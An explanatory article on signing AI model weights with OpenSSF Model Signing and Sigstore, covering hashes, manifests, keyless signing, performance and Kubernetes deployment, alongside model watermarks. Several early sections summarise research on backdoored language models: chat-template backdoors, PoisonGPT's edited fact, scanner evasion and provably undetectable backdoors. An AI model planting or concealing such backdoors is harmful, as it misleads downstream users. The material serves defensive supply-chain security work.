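# Cryptographic signing of AI model weights, and its combination with watermarks as a second authentication factor

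## The basics of model files, digital signatures and watermarks

Model signing attaches a digital signature to a machine learning model's files so that anyone who downloads them can check that they haven't been changed and see who vouches for them. Model watermarking hides a mark in the model's numerical weights so that the owner can still recognize the model after others have modified it. A signature stops matching if even one bit of the files changes, whether an attacker changed it or a user who wanted a smaller file. A watermark can survive such changes, so it is poor evidence that a file is intact. The two can be combined, with the watermark serving as a second authentication factor, roughly as a PIN does for a bank card.

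Model signing is needed because the team that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) is usually not the team that puts it into production. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives this as a reason for its model-signing project. Models can pass between these teams through hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files.

### What a released model contains

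A language model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that are set by training. Seven billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each come to 14 GB, usually split over several files. A model's whole repository can be larger. For example, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral-7B at 27.47 GB, which is the total for every file in its repository.

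Many publishers store weights in a format called safetensors, whose layout is documented on docs.rs. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header, which is readable text listing the name, number type and shape of each block of numbers. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves, billions of values such as 0.0131 and −0.0074, with no explanation of what each one does.

The weights need other components to run. A configuration file gives the number and size of the network's layers. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that the network works on. A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the example of two chat models, Mistral and Zephyr, that were fine-tuned (trained further on new data) from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but expect different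 chat formats. The template therefore has to be distributed with the weights.

Attackers can also target the template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how an attacker can rewrite it, without changing any weights, so that it inserts hidden instructions when the input contains a chosen phrase and otherwise works exactly like the original. In GGUF, a popular single-file format for quantized models (models stored with fewer bits per weight), the template is in the same binary file as the weights, where few users would think to look. A check that covers only the weights therefore doesn't detect changes to the template.

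### Why nobody can see an altered weight

Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal whether someone has changed them, because no single weight is right or wrong by itself. Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT*, a demonstration from 2023, shows that a deliberate change can leave the rest of a model's behavior almost intact. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and overwrote one fact in it with an editing method called ROME. According to the AI Incident Database, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the moon. Mithril Security uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name deliberately close to a real one. The original and edited models differed in accuracy by 0.1% on the ToxiGen benchmark. A tester would have found the edit only by happening to ask about the moon landing.

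Scanners can work better than inspection by eye, at least for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them.

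Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further by searching for the trigger without running the suspect model. In two small language models, a statistic computed from the weights identified a word fragment of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight models trained with a penalty to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first at some single location in the network. An attacker who knows the method can therefore make the trigger harder to find. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger to find; it gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

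Theoretical work suggests that some alterations will stay out of reach of any scanner. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid a faint signal in a small part of the final layers of image classifiers and covered it with random noise. They then proved that telling the result from a harmless model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as a known statistical problem, sparse PCA detection. In that problem someone receives a batch of random vectors with d entries each and has to decide between two sources:

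- pure noise, N(0, I)
- noise that varies slightly more in one direction, N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here v is a secret direction that involves only k of the d entries, and θ is the strength of the extra variation. When k is at most about √d and θ is small enough, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect the extra variation, even with access to every weight.

The attack also worked in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger succeeded more than 93% of the time, and across all the experiments three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The attack lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a user without the original model might never notice. The proof covers image classifiers but not language models.

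*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of networks, those whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The trainer can choose that matrix so as to know a secret vector z that barely changes the output when added to any input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely. No test, however much computing power it uses, can distinguish the tampered weights from honest ones with an advantage above roughly √(m/n). The theorem also restricts the later layers and the inputs, and today's language models do not meet its conditions.

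Training leaves strong fluctuations and correlations in the weights of real networks, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that these can resemble planted structure, so a detector sensitive enough to detect such structure would also raise many false alarms.

All of this concerns a suspect file on its own. A byte-by-byte comparison with a trusted original would easily expose any edit, but someone who already had the original would not need to download the file.

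### Hashes, signatures, certificates and message authentication codes

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, whether the input is a short note or 14 GB of weights. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists two properties that an approved function should have. It should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash fixed in advance. It should also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so in practice two files with equal hashes are identical.

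A hash has no author, however. An attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can usually replace the hash printed next to them. A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys, a private key *sk* that the signer keeps secret and a public key *pk* that everyone may know. For a file *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

and publishes σ with the file. The recipient hashes the file again and runs

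Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ),

which returns accept or reject. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can sign, while anyone with the public key can verify. The recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed, so the signer cannot easily deny it later; cryptographers call this non-repudiation. Everything rests on the secrecy of the private key. A thief who has it can produce signatures as good as the owner's. For a model the signed data is normally a manifest, a list of all the files with the hash of each.

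A public key is a long number that does not show whose key it is. A certificate links the key to its owner. NIST's *certificate* entry describes it as a set of data that contains the public key, identifies its owner and carries the signature of a certification authority, a party that others already trust. Anyone who relies on a certificate must therefore trust the authority that signed it. In 2011 hackers broke into one such authority, DigiNotar, and the attack led to public logs that anyone can search for wrongly issued certificates.

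A message authentication code (MAC) resembles a signature, but the same secret key both creates and checks it. A publisher can give strangers the public key for checking a signature because that key cannot create one, but anyone who can check a MAC can also forge it. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry accordingly lists integrity and authenticity as properties MACs provide, but not non-repudiation. A MAC suits two machines inside one company, but not a publisher with a million unknown downloaders.

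### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark here means a mark deliberately put into a model's weights, not into the text or images the model produces. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 190 contributions, describes two uses that require opposite designs. An owner who wants to prove copyright needs a robust watermark, which survives later changes to the weights, while detecting tampering requires a fragile watermark, which breaks when the weights change.

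White-box watermark detection reads the model's weights, while black-box detection only sends queries to the running model and examines its answers. *EmbTracker* (2026) notes that an investigator often has no access to a suspect model's weights, and black-box marks exist for that situation. Most of them are "zero-bit", meaning the test shows whether a mark is present but yields no message naming the owner.

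Many black-box watermarks are technically backdoors. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answer. Bogdanov and colleagues say their construction can also serve as a watermark, because a trainer can prove authorship by revealing the vector z, and anyone can check the proof by running the model on two inputs. Hidden changes are hard to find, which is a problem for users but helps an owner hide a mark from thieves.

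A fingerprint, by contrast, is a distinctive, measurable property that a model already has. It may lie in the weights or in the model's answers to inputs near its decision boundary, where a copy is more likely than an independently trained model to agree with the original. Fingerprints taken from answers alone are less reliable, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because a model's outputs vary more than its weights do.

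The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for both added marks and natural traits. The well-known method Instructional Fingerprinting trains a secret question and answer into the model, and *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) correctly classifies it as an injected watermark. A file's hash is also sometimes called its fingerprint. Below, "fingerprint" refers only to a measured property, not an added mark.

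### Three questions about a model

People who ask whether a model is "authentic" may have any of three questions in mind.

**Integrity** means that a model file has the same bytes as the original. Comparing the file's hash with a reference hash shows whether it does, provided that the reference hash comes from a trustworthy source. A fragile watermark can also reveal a change to the weights, but not a change to the chat template.

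A digital signature shows who vouches for a model's weights when a certificate or some other evidence links the signing key to a person or organization. Anyone can sign the weights, including someone who did not train the model.

Robust watermarks and fingerprints are used to test whether one network descends from another. Their evidence is statistical, so the result depends on a threshold and can be a false positive or a false negative. A hash is useless for this test because a copy with one changed weight fails to match the original, just as a model trained from scratch does.

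In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list the question of a model's descent among the field's open problems. They also examined the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of provenance techniques. Developers may use such techniques without reporting them.

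### One model and six copies

Suppose that a publisher releases a model with 7 billion weights in about 14 GB of files, along with a signature over all of them, and that the weights also contain a robust watermark. Six things then circulate under the model's name:

- **The exact copy** sits on a mirror site, identical to the release in every bit.
- **The secretly altered copy** has one false fact edited into it, as in PoisonGPT.
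- **The quantized copy** stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks it to about 3.5 GB, so that it fits on a laptop.
- **The fine-tuned copy** comes from a hospital that trained the model further on medical text.
- **The unrelated model** is someone else's network with the publisher's name on it.
- **The API copy** runs on a company's servers. Customers send it text and get text back, and they have only the company's word for which model answers.

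Such mislabeling is easy. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe uploaders who imitated the names of reputable organizations. Researchers also once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models from other people's accounts.

| Copy | Same bytes as the release? | Does the publisher's signature cover it? | Descends from the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes, it is the same network |
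| Secretly altered | No | No | Yes |
| Quantized | No | No, unless the publisher signs the new files too | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | No | No, though the hospital can sign it | Yes |
| Unrelated | No | No | No |
| API | Customers cannot check | Customers cannot check | Only queries can test it |

The altered copy and the hospital's copy get nearly the same row. Both have changed bytes and both descend from the release, so a robust watermark that works as intended will appear in both. But the hospital can identify itself as the source of its changes, while the forger needs people to believe that nothing was changed.

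## How a signature over model weights is made and checked

To vouch for its own version of the model, the hospital has to sign a folder of many gigabytes of weights and several small files. In June 2025, OpenSSF published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size. NVIDIA already uses it for the models it publishes.

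The main software for OMS is model-signing, a Python library and command-line tool from Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing tools and services. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The latest listed release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), is from October 10, 2025, and labels its signatures as format version 1.0.

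### From a folder to a signed bundle

The tool first hashes the files in the model's folder, using SHA-256 unless the signer picks another function. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, it skips the files git uses for version control and any paths the signer excludes. The signature doesn't protect skipped files. Excluding a README does little harm, but if the chat template is excluded, an attacker could rewrite it without invalidating the signature.

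The tool then writes the manifest of file paths and hashes. One signature over this list covers all the files, because changing any file changes its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file were signed separately, users could mix signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

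Hashing the whole folder as one long block would close that gap, but anyone who needed a single file would have to download and hash everything. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that hubs often offer one model in several file formats. With a manifest, suitable software can check just the files the user needs.

Next, the tool puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard layout for claims about software. A statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which contains the claim. In OMS, the subject is the model's root hash, a single hash computed from all the file hashes (contributor ralphbean, in the project discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*). The predicate contains the list of files.

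The tool signs this statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). If *m* is the statement and *t* is a label for its type, the signature is

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(PAE(*t*, *m*))).

Pre-authentication encoding (PAE) joins *t* and *m*, with the length of each written before it, so that nobody can shift bytes from one to the other. Including the label prevents an attacker from passing off a signature on one type of document as a signature on another.

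The last layer is the Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The tool saves the bundle as a text file, named model.sig by default, which the publisher can put beside the weights.

The signature is "detached", meaning it sits outside the files it covers. CoSAI considered storing it inside the model files but rejected the idea because every model format, including future ones, would need its own extension. A signature inside a file would also change that file's hash, so the software would have to know which bytes to skip when hashing. With a detached signature, a publisher can sign an old model without changing its files.

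A detached signature also makes it easier to add other attestations later, such as a record of how the publisher trained the model, the results of a security scan, or test results from a company that downloaded the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the OMS signature should not cover these records, because adding one would then invalidate the original signature. The drawback is that someone can delete an attestation without breaking the signature. The proposed remedy is for users to reject any model that lacks the attestations they care about.

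### Three files and one flipped bit

A toy model with three one-letter files shows how the layers depend on each other. The hashes below are real SHA-256 values, cut to the first eight of their 64 hexadecimal digits.

| File | Content | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | a | ca978112 |
| model.safetensors | b | 3e23e816 |
| tokenizer.json | d | 18ac3e73 |

From these three hashes the tool computes a root hash *R*. Leaving out some technical fields, the statement then contains:

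```
subject:    toy-model          R
predicate:  config.json        ca978112...
            model.safetensors  3e23e816...
            tokenizer.json     18ac3e73...
```

The publisher signs the statement, and the tool writes model.sig.

Now suppose an attacker flips the last bit of the weights, changing the stored byte from 01100010, the letter b, to 01100011, the letter c. The new file's hash begins with 2e7d2c03 and has no visible relation to the old one. The signature still passes because the attacker has not changed model.sig, which contains the statement the publisher signed. The check fails at the next stage, when the verifier hashes model.safetensors and gets 2e7d2c03 instead of the 3e23e816 listed in the manifest.

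The attacker can write the new hash into the manifest so that the hashes match, but this changes the signed statement, so the publisher's signature is no longer valid for it. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new statement with a different key. That signature is mathematically valid and every hash matches, so a verifier can detect the change only by checking whose signature it is.

### The verifier's steps

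A full check of a model with a keyless signature has five parts:

1. **Signature.** The verifier opens the bundle and checks the signature over the statement with the public key.
2. **Signer.** The verifier compares the identity in the certificate with the one they expect, including the service that the signer logged in with.
3. **Log entry.** The verifier checks proof that the public log contains this signing event.
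4. **Hashes.** The verifier hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the manifest.
5. **Missing and extra files.** The verifier checks that the folder and the manifest list the same files, apart from paths that the signer left out.

Software can do some of these checks in a different order, but it has to complete all of them before anyone uses the model. Signatures made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate have no log entry to check.

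The second step needs information from outside the download. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation explains that signing works with default settings but verification doesn't, because there is no sensible default for whom to trust. Copying the expected identity from the same page as the weights is as risky as copying a hash from there. The user also has to name the right login service. In *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, Li (2025) signed a model through GitHub and notes that verification fails if the user names Google instead.

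Steps 4 and 5 are easy to get wrong in homemade software. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, a note on an early version of the format, Maruseac warns about verifiers that only check whether each file's hash appears somewhere in the signed list. Such a verifier would accept the toy model even if someone swapped the names of config.json and tokenizer.json, because both hashes would still be in the list. It would also overlook a deleted file. Sigstore's own tool rejected a signed copy of IBM's Granite model after Red Hat deleted config.json from it.

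Extra files can be just as dangerous. An attacker could leave every signed file intact and add a new one, which model-loading software may read simply because it is there. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option, new in version 1.1.0, to ignore unsigned files. This is convenient for folders that contain notes or logs, but it turns off the part of step 5 that checks for extra files.

The same page records a more basic failure in version 1.0, whose command-line tool could report that verification had passed, and exit with the success code, after the signature check had failed. An automated pipeline that checked only the exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

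CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory, because someone with access to the machine could alter the files in between.

### Three ways to hold a key

OMS lets the publisher choose the kind of key. The three main options differ in what the verifier must trust and how much damage someone could do with a stolen key.

| | Bare key pair | Organization's certificate | Keyless signing |
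|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier must trust** | The source of the public key | The certification authority and the organization's handling of its key | The login service, Sigstore's certification authority and its log |
| **Secret that needs long-term protection** | The private key | The private key | The login account |
| **After a theft of that secret** | The thief can sign until every verifier drops the key | The thief can sign until the certificate expires or verifiers learn that it has been revoked | The thief can sign until the owner regains the account, and each signature appears in the log |

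A bare key pair is the simplest option and needs no outside service. It suits a company that checks its own models on its own servers, because the company can install the public key on them directly. Distributing the key is harder for a publisher that doesn't know its users, especially if the private key is stolen. The publisher must then get a new public key to every user and persuade them to stop accepting the old one.

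With a certificate, the verifier needs to know only the certification authority's key and can accept new signing keys that the authority certifies. If a signing key is stolen, the publisher can revoke its certificate. But without a trustworthy record of when each signature was made, a verifier cannot distinguish the publisher's old signatures from new ones that the thief has backdated, so the publisher may have to sign every model again.

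Special hardware lowers the risk of key theft for both options. Version 1.1.0 of the library added support for PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that keep a private key inside and sign on request. These devices range from USB keys to the security modules in data centers. sampras343's *Model Transparency Go*, a version of the software in another programming language, gives instructions for a YubiKey and Amazon's CloudHSM. An intruder who controls the computer may still be able to request signatures while the device is connected, but usually can't copy the key.

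The SolarWinds attackers inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can follow from a leaked signing key, but it fits that argument poorly, and none of the three options would have prevented it.

### Short-lived certificates and the public log

Keyless signing still uses a key, but only briefly. The signer logs in with an ordinary account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the login service issues a token that confirms the account. The signing software creates a fresh key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that links the key to the account. The software signs the model, records the event in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and discards the private key.

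According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Users can still check the signature years later, because they need only evidence that the certificate was valid when the publisher signed, which the time in the log entry provides.

An automated process can sign weights in the same way. The certificate then identifies, for example, a workflow file in a GitHub repository. This can be more informative than a person's e-mail address, because it connects the signature to the process that produced the model.

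The log has to convince users that it contains an entry without making them download all of it. It does this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the top of the tree is

*T* = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₁ and H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄). The user combines them with *h*₂ and checks that the result is *T*, which the log operator has signed. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with a billion entries, 30 hashes are enough, or 960 bytes. The bundle includes this proof, so a user can check it offline, as *Cosign v3 is now available* mentions.

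A log makes secret signing much harder, though it cannot stop a thief from signing. Someone who breaks into a publisher's account and signs a false model has to leave a public entry under the publisher's name, because verifiers reject a keyless signature without one. The publisher will notice the entry only if someone checks the log, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor it for their own identity and is developing a tool that does so. Google (2025) mentions that a log also protects against "split views", in which a dishonest publisher gives different users different versions of what should be the same model.

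The public log stores the signer's certificate, which contains the signer's identity, so a person who signs with a private e-mail address publishes that address permanently. A company may also not want competitors to see when it signs new models. Since version 1.1.0, the library has supported private Sigstore installations, whose logs outsiders cannot search, but users then have to trust the company that runs the log.

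Keyless signing also makes the login account the most valuable target for attackers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on the model hub Kaggle that signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub, so authors had nothing new to learn. But someone who stole an account could presumably get a valid signature just as easily, and the leaked Hugging Face tokens show that upload credentials are sometimes exposed.

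### The cost of hashing large models

Computing the signature takes a tiny fraction of a second whatever the size of the model, because the tool signs only the short statement. Hashing takes far longer because the tool has to read every byte of the weights.

Sigstore published an undated table of timings for a pre-1.0 version of the tool. The table includes Falcon-7B, which has 14 GB of files, like the example model here. Each timing comes from a single run.

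| Machine | Method | Signing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual CPUs (AMD EPYC 7B12), 200 GB of memory | Directory hashed as a tree | 12.2 s | 11.8 s |
| Same | 1 GB pieces hashed in parallel | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 2 virtual CPUs (Intel Xeon, 2.20 GHz), 4 GB of memory | Directory hashed as a tree | 2 min 4 s | 2 min 2 s |
| Same | 1 GB pieces hashed in parallel | about 2 min | 2 min 3 s |

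Splitting files into pieces made verification more than six times as fast on the large machine but no faster on the small one. The small machine processed about 115 MB per second with either method, so its disk may have been the bottleneck.

At the same speeds, a model with a trillion 16-bit weights (2 TB) would take about four minutes to verify with the fastest setup and nearly five hours with the slowest. Even four minutes might matter to a company that starts hundreds of servers a day and checks the model on each of them, though it would hardly matter to a publisher who signs the model once.

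The current library hashes whole files by default and can instead hash them in 1 GB pieces, which makes the manifest longer. Version 1.1.0 also added BLAKE3, a hash function that by itself spreads the work on a single file over many processor cores. A verifier doesn't have to load a whole model into memory at once to check it as one block, because hash functions can process a file in small pieces. Sigstore's tool reads 1 MB at a time by default. Red Hat nonetheless lists memory use as another drawback of signing a model as one block.

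### Sentry: checking a model as it loads

Checking weights on disk leaves a short interval before the model runs, and can also slow loading on fast servers. Some servers move weights from storage straight into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), bypassing the main processor that would normally hash them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive.

GPUs are fast when they can run thousands of small calculations at the same time. Ordinary SHA-256 suits them poorly because it processes a file in blocks and needs the result of each block before it can start the next. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them independently and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one in the transparency log.

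The layers of a loaded model are scattered across GPU memory, which complicates hashing. Gan and Ghodsi tried three solutions. Copying all the layers into one continuous area was fast but needed as much extra memory as the model itself, 8.6 GB for the 1.6-billion-weight GPT2-XL. Hashing layer by layer was usually the slowest, but it shows which layers have changed, which is useful when someone has fine-tuned only a few. The best general method leaves the layers in place and uses a lookup table to find each block. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

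On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this last method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a baseline on a 64-core AMD processor, depending on the hash function. The factor of 269 is for SHA-3, which the current Sigstore library does not offer. For SHA-256, the library's default, the method was at most about 30 times as fast on that GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. The baseline also hashed the data sequentially, and Sigstore's timings show that parallel hashing alone can save most of the time on a large machine. Sentry's speedup over a well-tuned CPU program would therefore be smaller. Signing a single hash took about 9 milliseconds.

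Sentry can also authenticate training data, which poses a different problem. Training software shuffles the examples, often mixing data from several providers, so a hash that depends on their order would never match. Sentry uses a "lattice hash", which adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

LtHash(*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

Here each *h*(*M*ᵢ) is a list of numbers, and Sentry adds the lists position by position. The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so Sentry can keep a running total for each provider and compare it with the signed value at the end. The user therefore learns that the data was wrong only after Sentry has processed the whole set. Sentry's complete data pipeline ran up to 27 times as fast as the CPU version for CIFAR-10, and up to 10 times as fast for a set of text questions.

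The experiments stopped at 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and Sentry works only on NVIDIA hardware. On the test system, direct loading worked only in a compatibility mode that still went through the main processor's memory. More importantly for a user, Sentry hashes the weights in memory and not the files on disk, so its hashes don't match those in an OMS manifest, and the chat template and tokenizer need a separate check.

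### Signature algorithms and their sizes

When a publisher signs with a key pair, Sigstore's library uses ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The starting point *G* is public, and adding *n* copies of it together gives the curve's neutral element. The private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of *G*. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but no known method for ordinary computers can recover *d* from *Q* in a realistic time.

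To sign a message whose hash is the number *z*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

*r* = the x-coordinate of *kG*, mod *n*
*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*.

The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. The verifier, who knows *Q* but not *d*, computes the point

*P* = *s*⁻¹*zG* + *s*⁻¹*rQ*

and accepts if its x-coordinate, mod *n*, equals *r*. This works because *Q* = *dG*, so *P* = *s*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*)*G* = *kG*. The number *k* must never repeat. From two signatures with the same *k*, anyone can solve the equations for *k* and then for the private key.

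On the common curve P-256, *r* and *s* are 32 bytes each, so a signature is 64 bytes plus a few for formatting. The library also accepts the larger curves P-384 and P-521, and the Go version lists RSA, an older algorithm with longer signatures.

A large enough quantum computer could compute *d* from *Q*, forge signatures, and break RSA too. In August 2024 NIST published two signature standards designed to resist such machines. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on the strength of a hash function, so it makes fewer assumptions, but its signatures are much larger.

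| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 | 64 | 64 | No |
| ECDSA, P-384 | 96 | 96 | No |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | about 390 | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 1,312 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 1,952 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 32 | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 | 32 | Yes |

These sizes hardly matter for a single model, because even the largest signature in the table is about a millionth the size of 14 GB of weights. Signature size matters more to a service such as Sigstore, which handles certificates and log entries for huge numbers of small software packages.

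The library's release notes up to version 1.1.1 list no post-quantum option. A publisher who expects people to use a model for decades could add a post-quantum signature with other software, since detached signatures are separate files and a model can have more than one. Publishers can also re-sign the same weights later, as long as they still have a copy they trust.

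## What a valid signature shows about integrity and origin

A valid signature over a model supports one exact claim: the files on disk are, bit for bit, the files in a manifest that someone signed with a particular private key. If the manifest *M* lists the hashes *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ for the files *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, the verifier has established that

Verify(*pk*, H(*M*), σ) = accept, and H(*f*ᵢ) = *h*ᵢ for every *i*.

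To infer the claim from these equations, the verifier must assume that nobody can find two files with the same hash, that only the expected signer can use the private key, and that *pk* belongs to that signer. Even then, the claim covers only the listed files at the moment of the check.

### Models that were harmful before signing

If Mithril Security had signed PoisonGPT under its own name, the signature would have been valid and the model would still have given the wrong answer about the moon landing. A signer may also be unaware of a problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with model training. Anyone who signed the weights after such a run would also have signed the effects of the interference.

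*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) cites the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool for Linux, as proof that signed software packages remain vulnerable when an attacker deceives the people who hold the keys.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication. If the hashes in the two signatures differ, someone changed the model in between. Signing early gives a malicious insider less time to tamper with the model, but it doesn't help against poisoned training data. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) accept in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. They propose, but have not yet tested, a gate that also scans each model, bans file formats that can run code during loading, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model based on the results.

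A signature becomes more useful once someone discovers the harm. The manifest identifies exactly which files are bad, anyone can check whether they have them, and the signer can't easily deny having released them.

A valid signature can also belong to the wrong model or version. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older one from the same publisher, perhaps one with a known flaw, or with a different model. Every hash still matches, and the signer is still the expected one. To detect the swap, the verifier has to compare the model name and version in the signed statement with those requested.

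### Files that the signature leaves out

OMS covers the whole folder by default, but a publisher can choose to sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) concludes that unsigned wrapper scripts and configuration files can change a model's output while its signed weights stay intact, and that signing the full bundle blocks the attack.

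A "signed" label on a download page means little until the user knows which files the manifest lists. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads containing files the manifest doesn't list. Even a complete manifest covers only the released files. A company that runs the model for customers may add its own instructions to every prompt or filter the answers, and the publisher's signature covers neither.

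### Checks that come too early or never happen

OpenSSF recommends verifying a model's signature when the model arrives at a hub, and when someone selects it for an application or uses it to build another model. But models often start running without any of these checks. Kliukovkin's July 2026 study examines why this happens on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers.

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. Before a pod starts, an admission controller can reject it, for example if a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) lacks an approved signature. The model usually isn't in that image. On KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, the storage initializer downloads the weights after the controller has approved the pod.

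Kliukovkin compared four ways to deliver a model to KServe and asked whether an admission check could tie the approved reference to the bytes that later arrive.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Verifiable at admission? |
|---|---|---|
| Container image that runs beside the model server | Container runtime | Yes |
| Container image mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes node software | Yes |
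| Container image fetched by the storage initializer | Storage initializer | No |
| Files from cloud storage or a hub such as Hugging Face | Storage initializer | No |

"Yes" means a check is possible if the pod refers to the image by its hash. Current tools still need custom configuration before they check images mounted as volumes. Kliukovkin judges from KServe's documentation and defaults that the last path is the most common. An admission controller could look up a signature for those files in advance, but the files at that address might change before the download.

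The study therefore proposes that the storage initializer verify OMS signatures. In strict mode, the pod doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashes. A missing signature has to count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. However, this also lets the same attacker keep the service from starting. A second mode only warns operators, which offers no protection but lets them find unsigned models before they switch to strict mode. At the time of the study, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

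Saving time is a weak reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin timed downloads on one cloud server with 8 virtual CPUs and 32 GB of memory, using test files made mostly of random data.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

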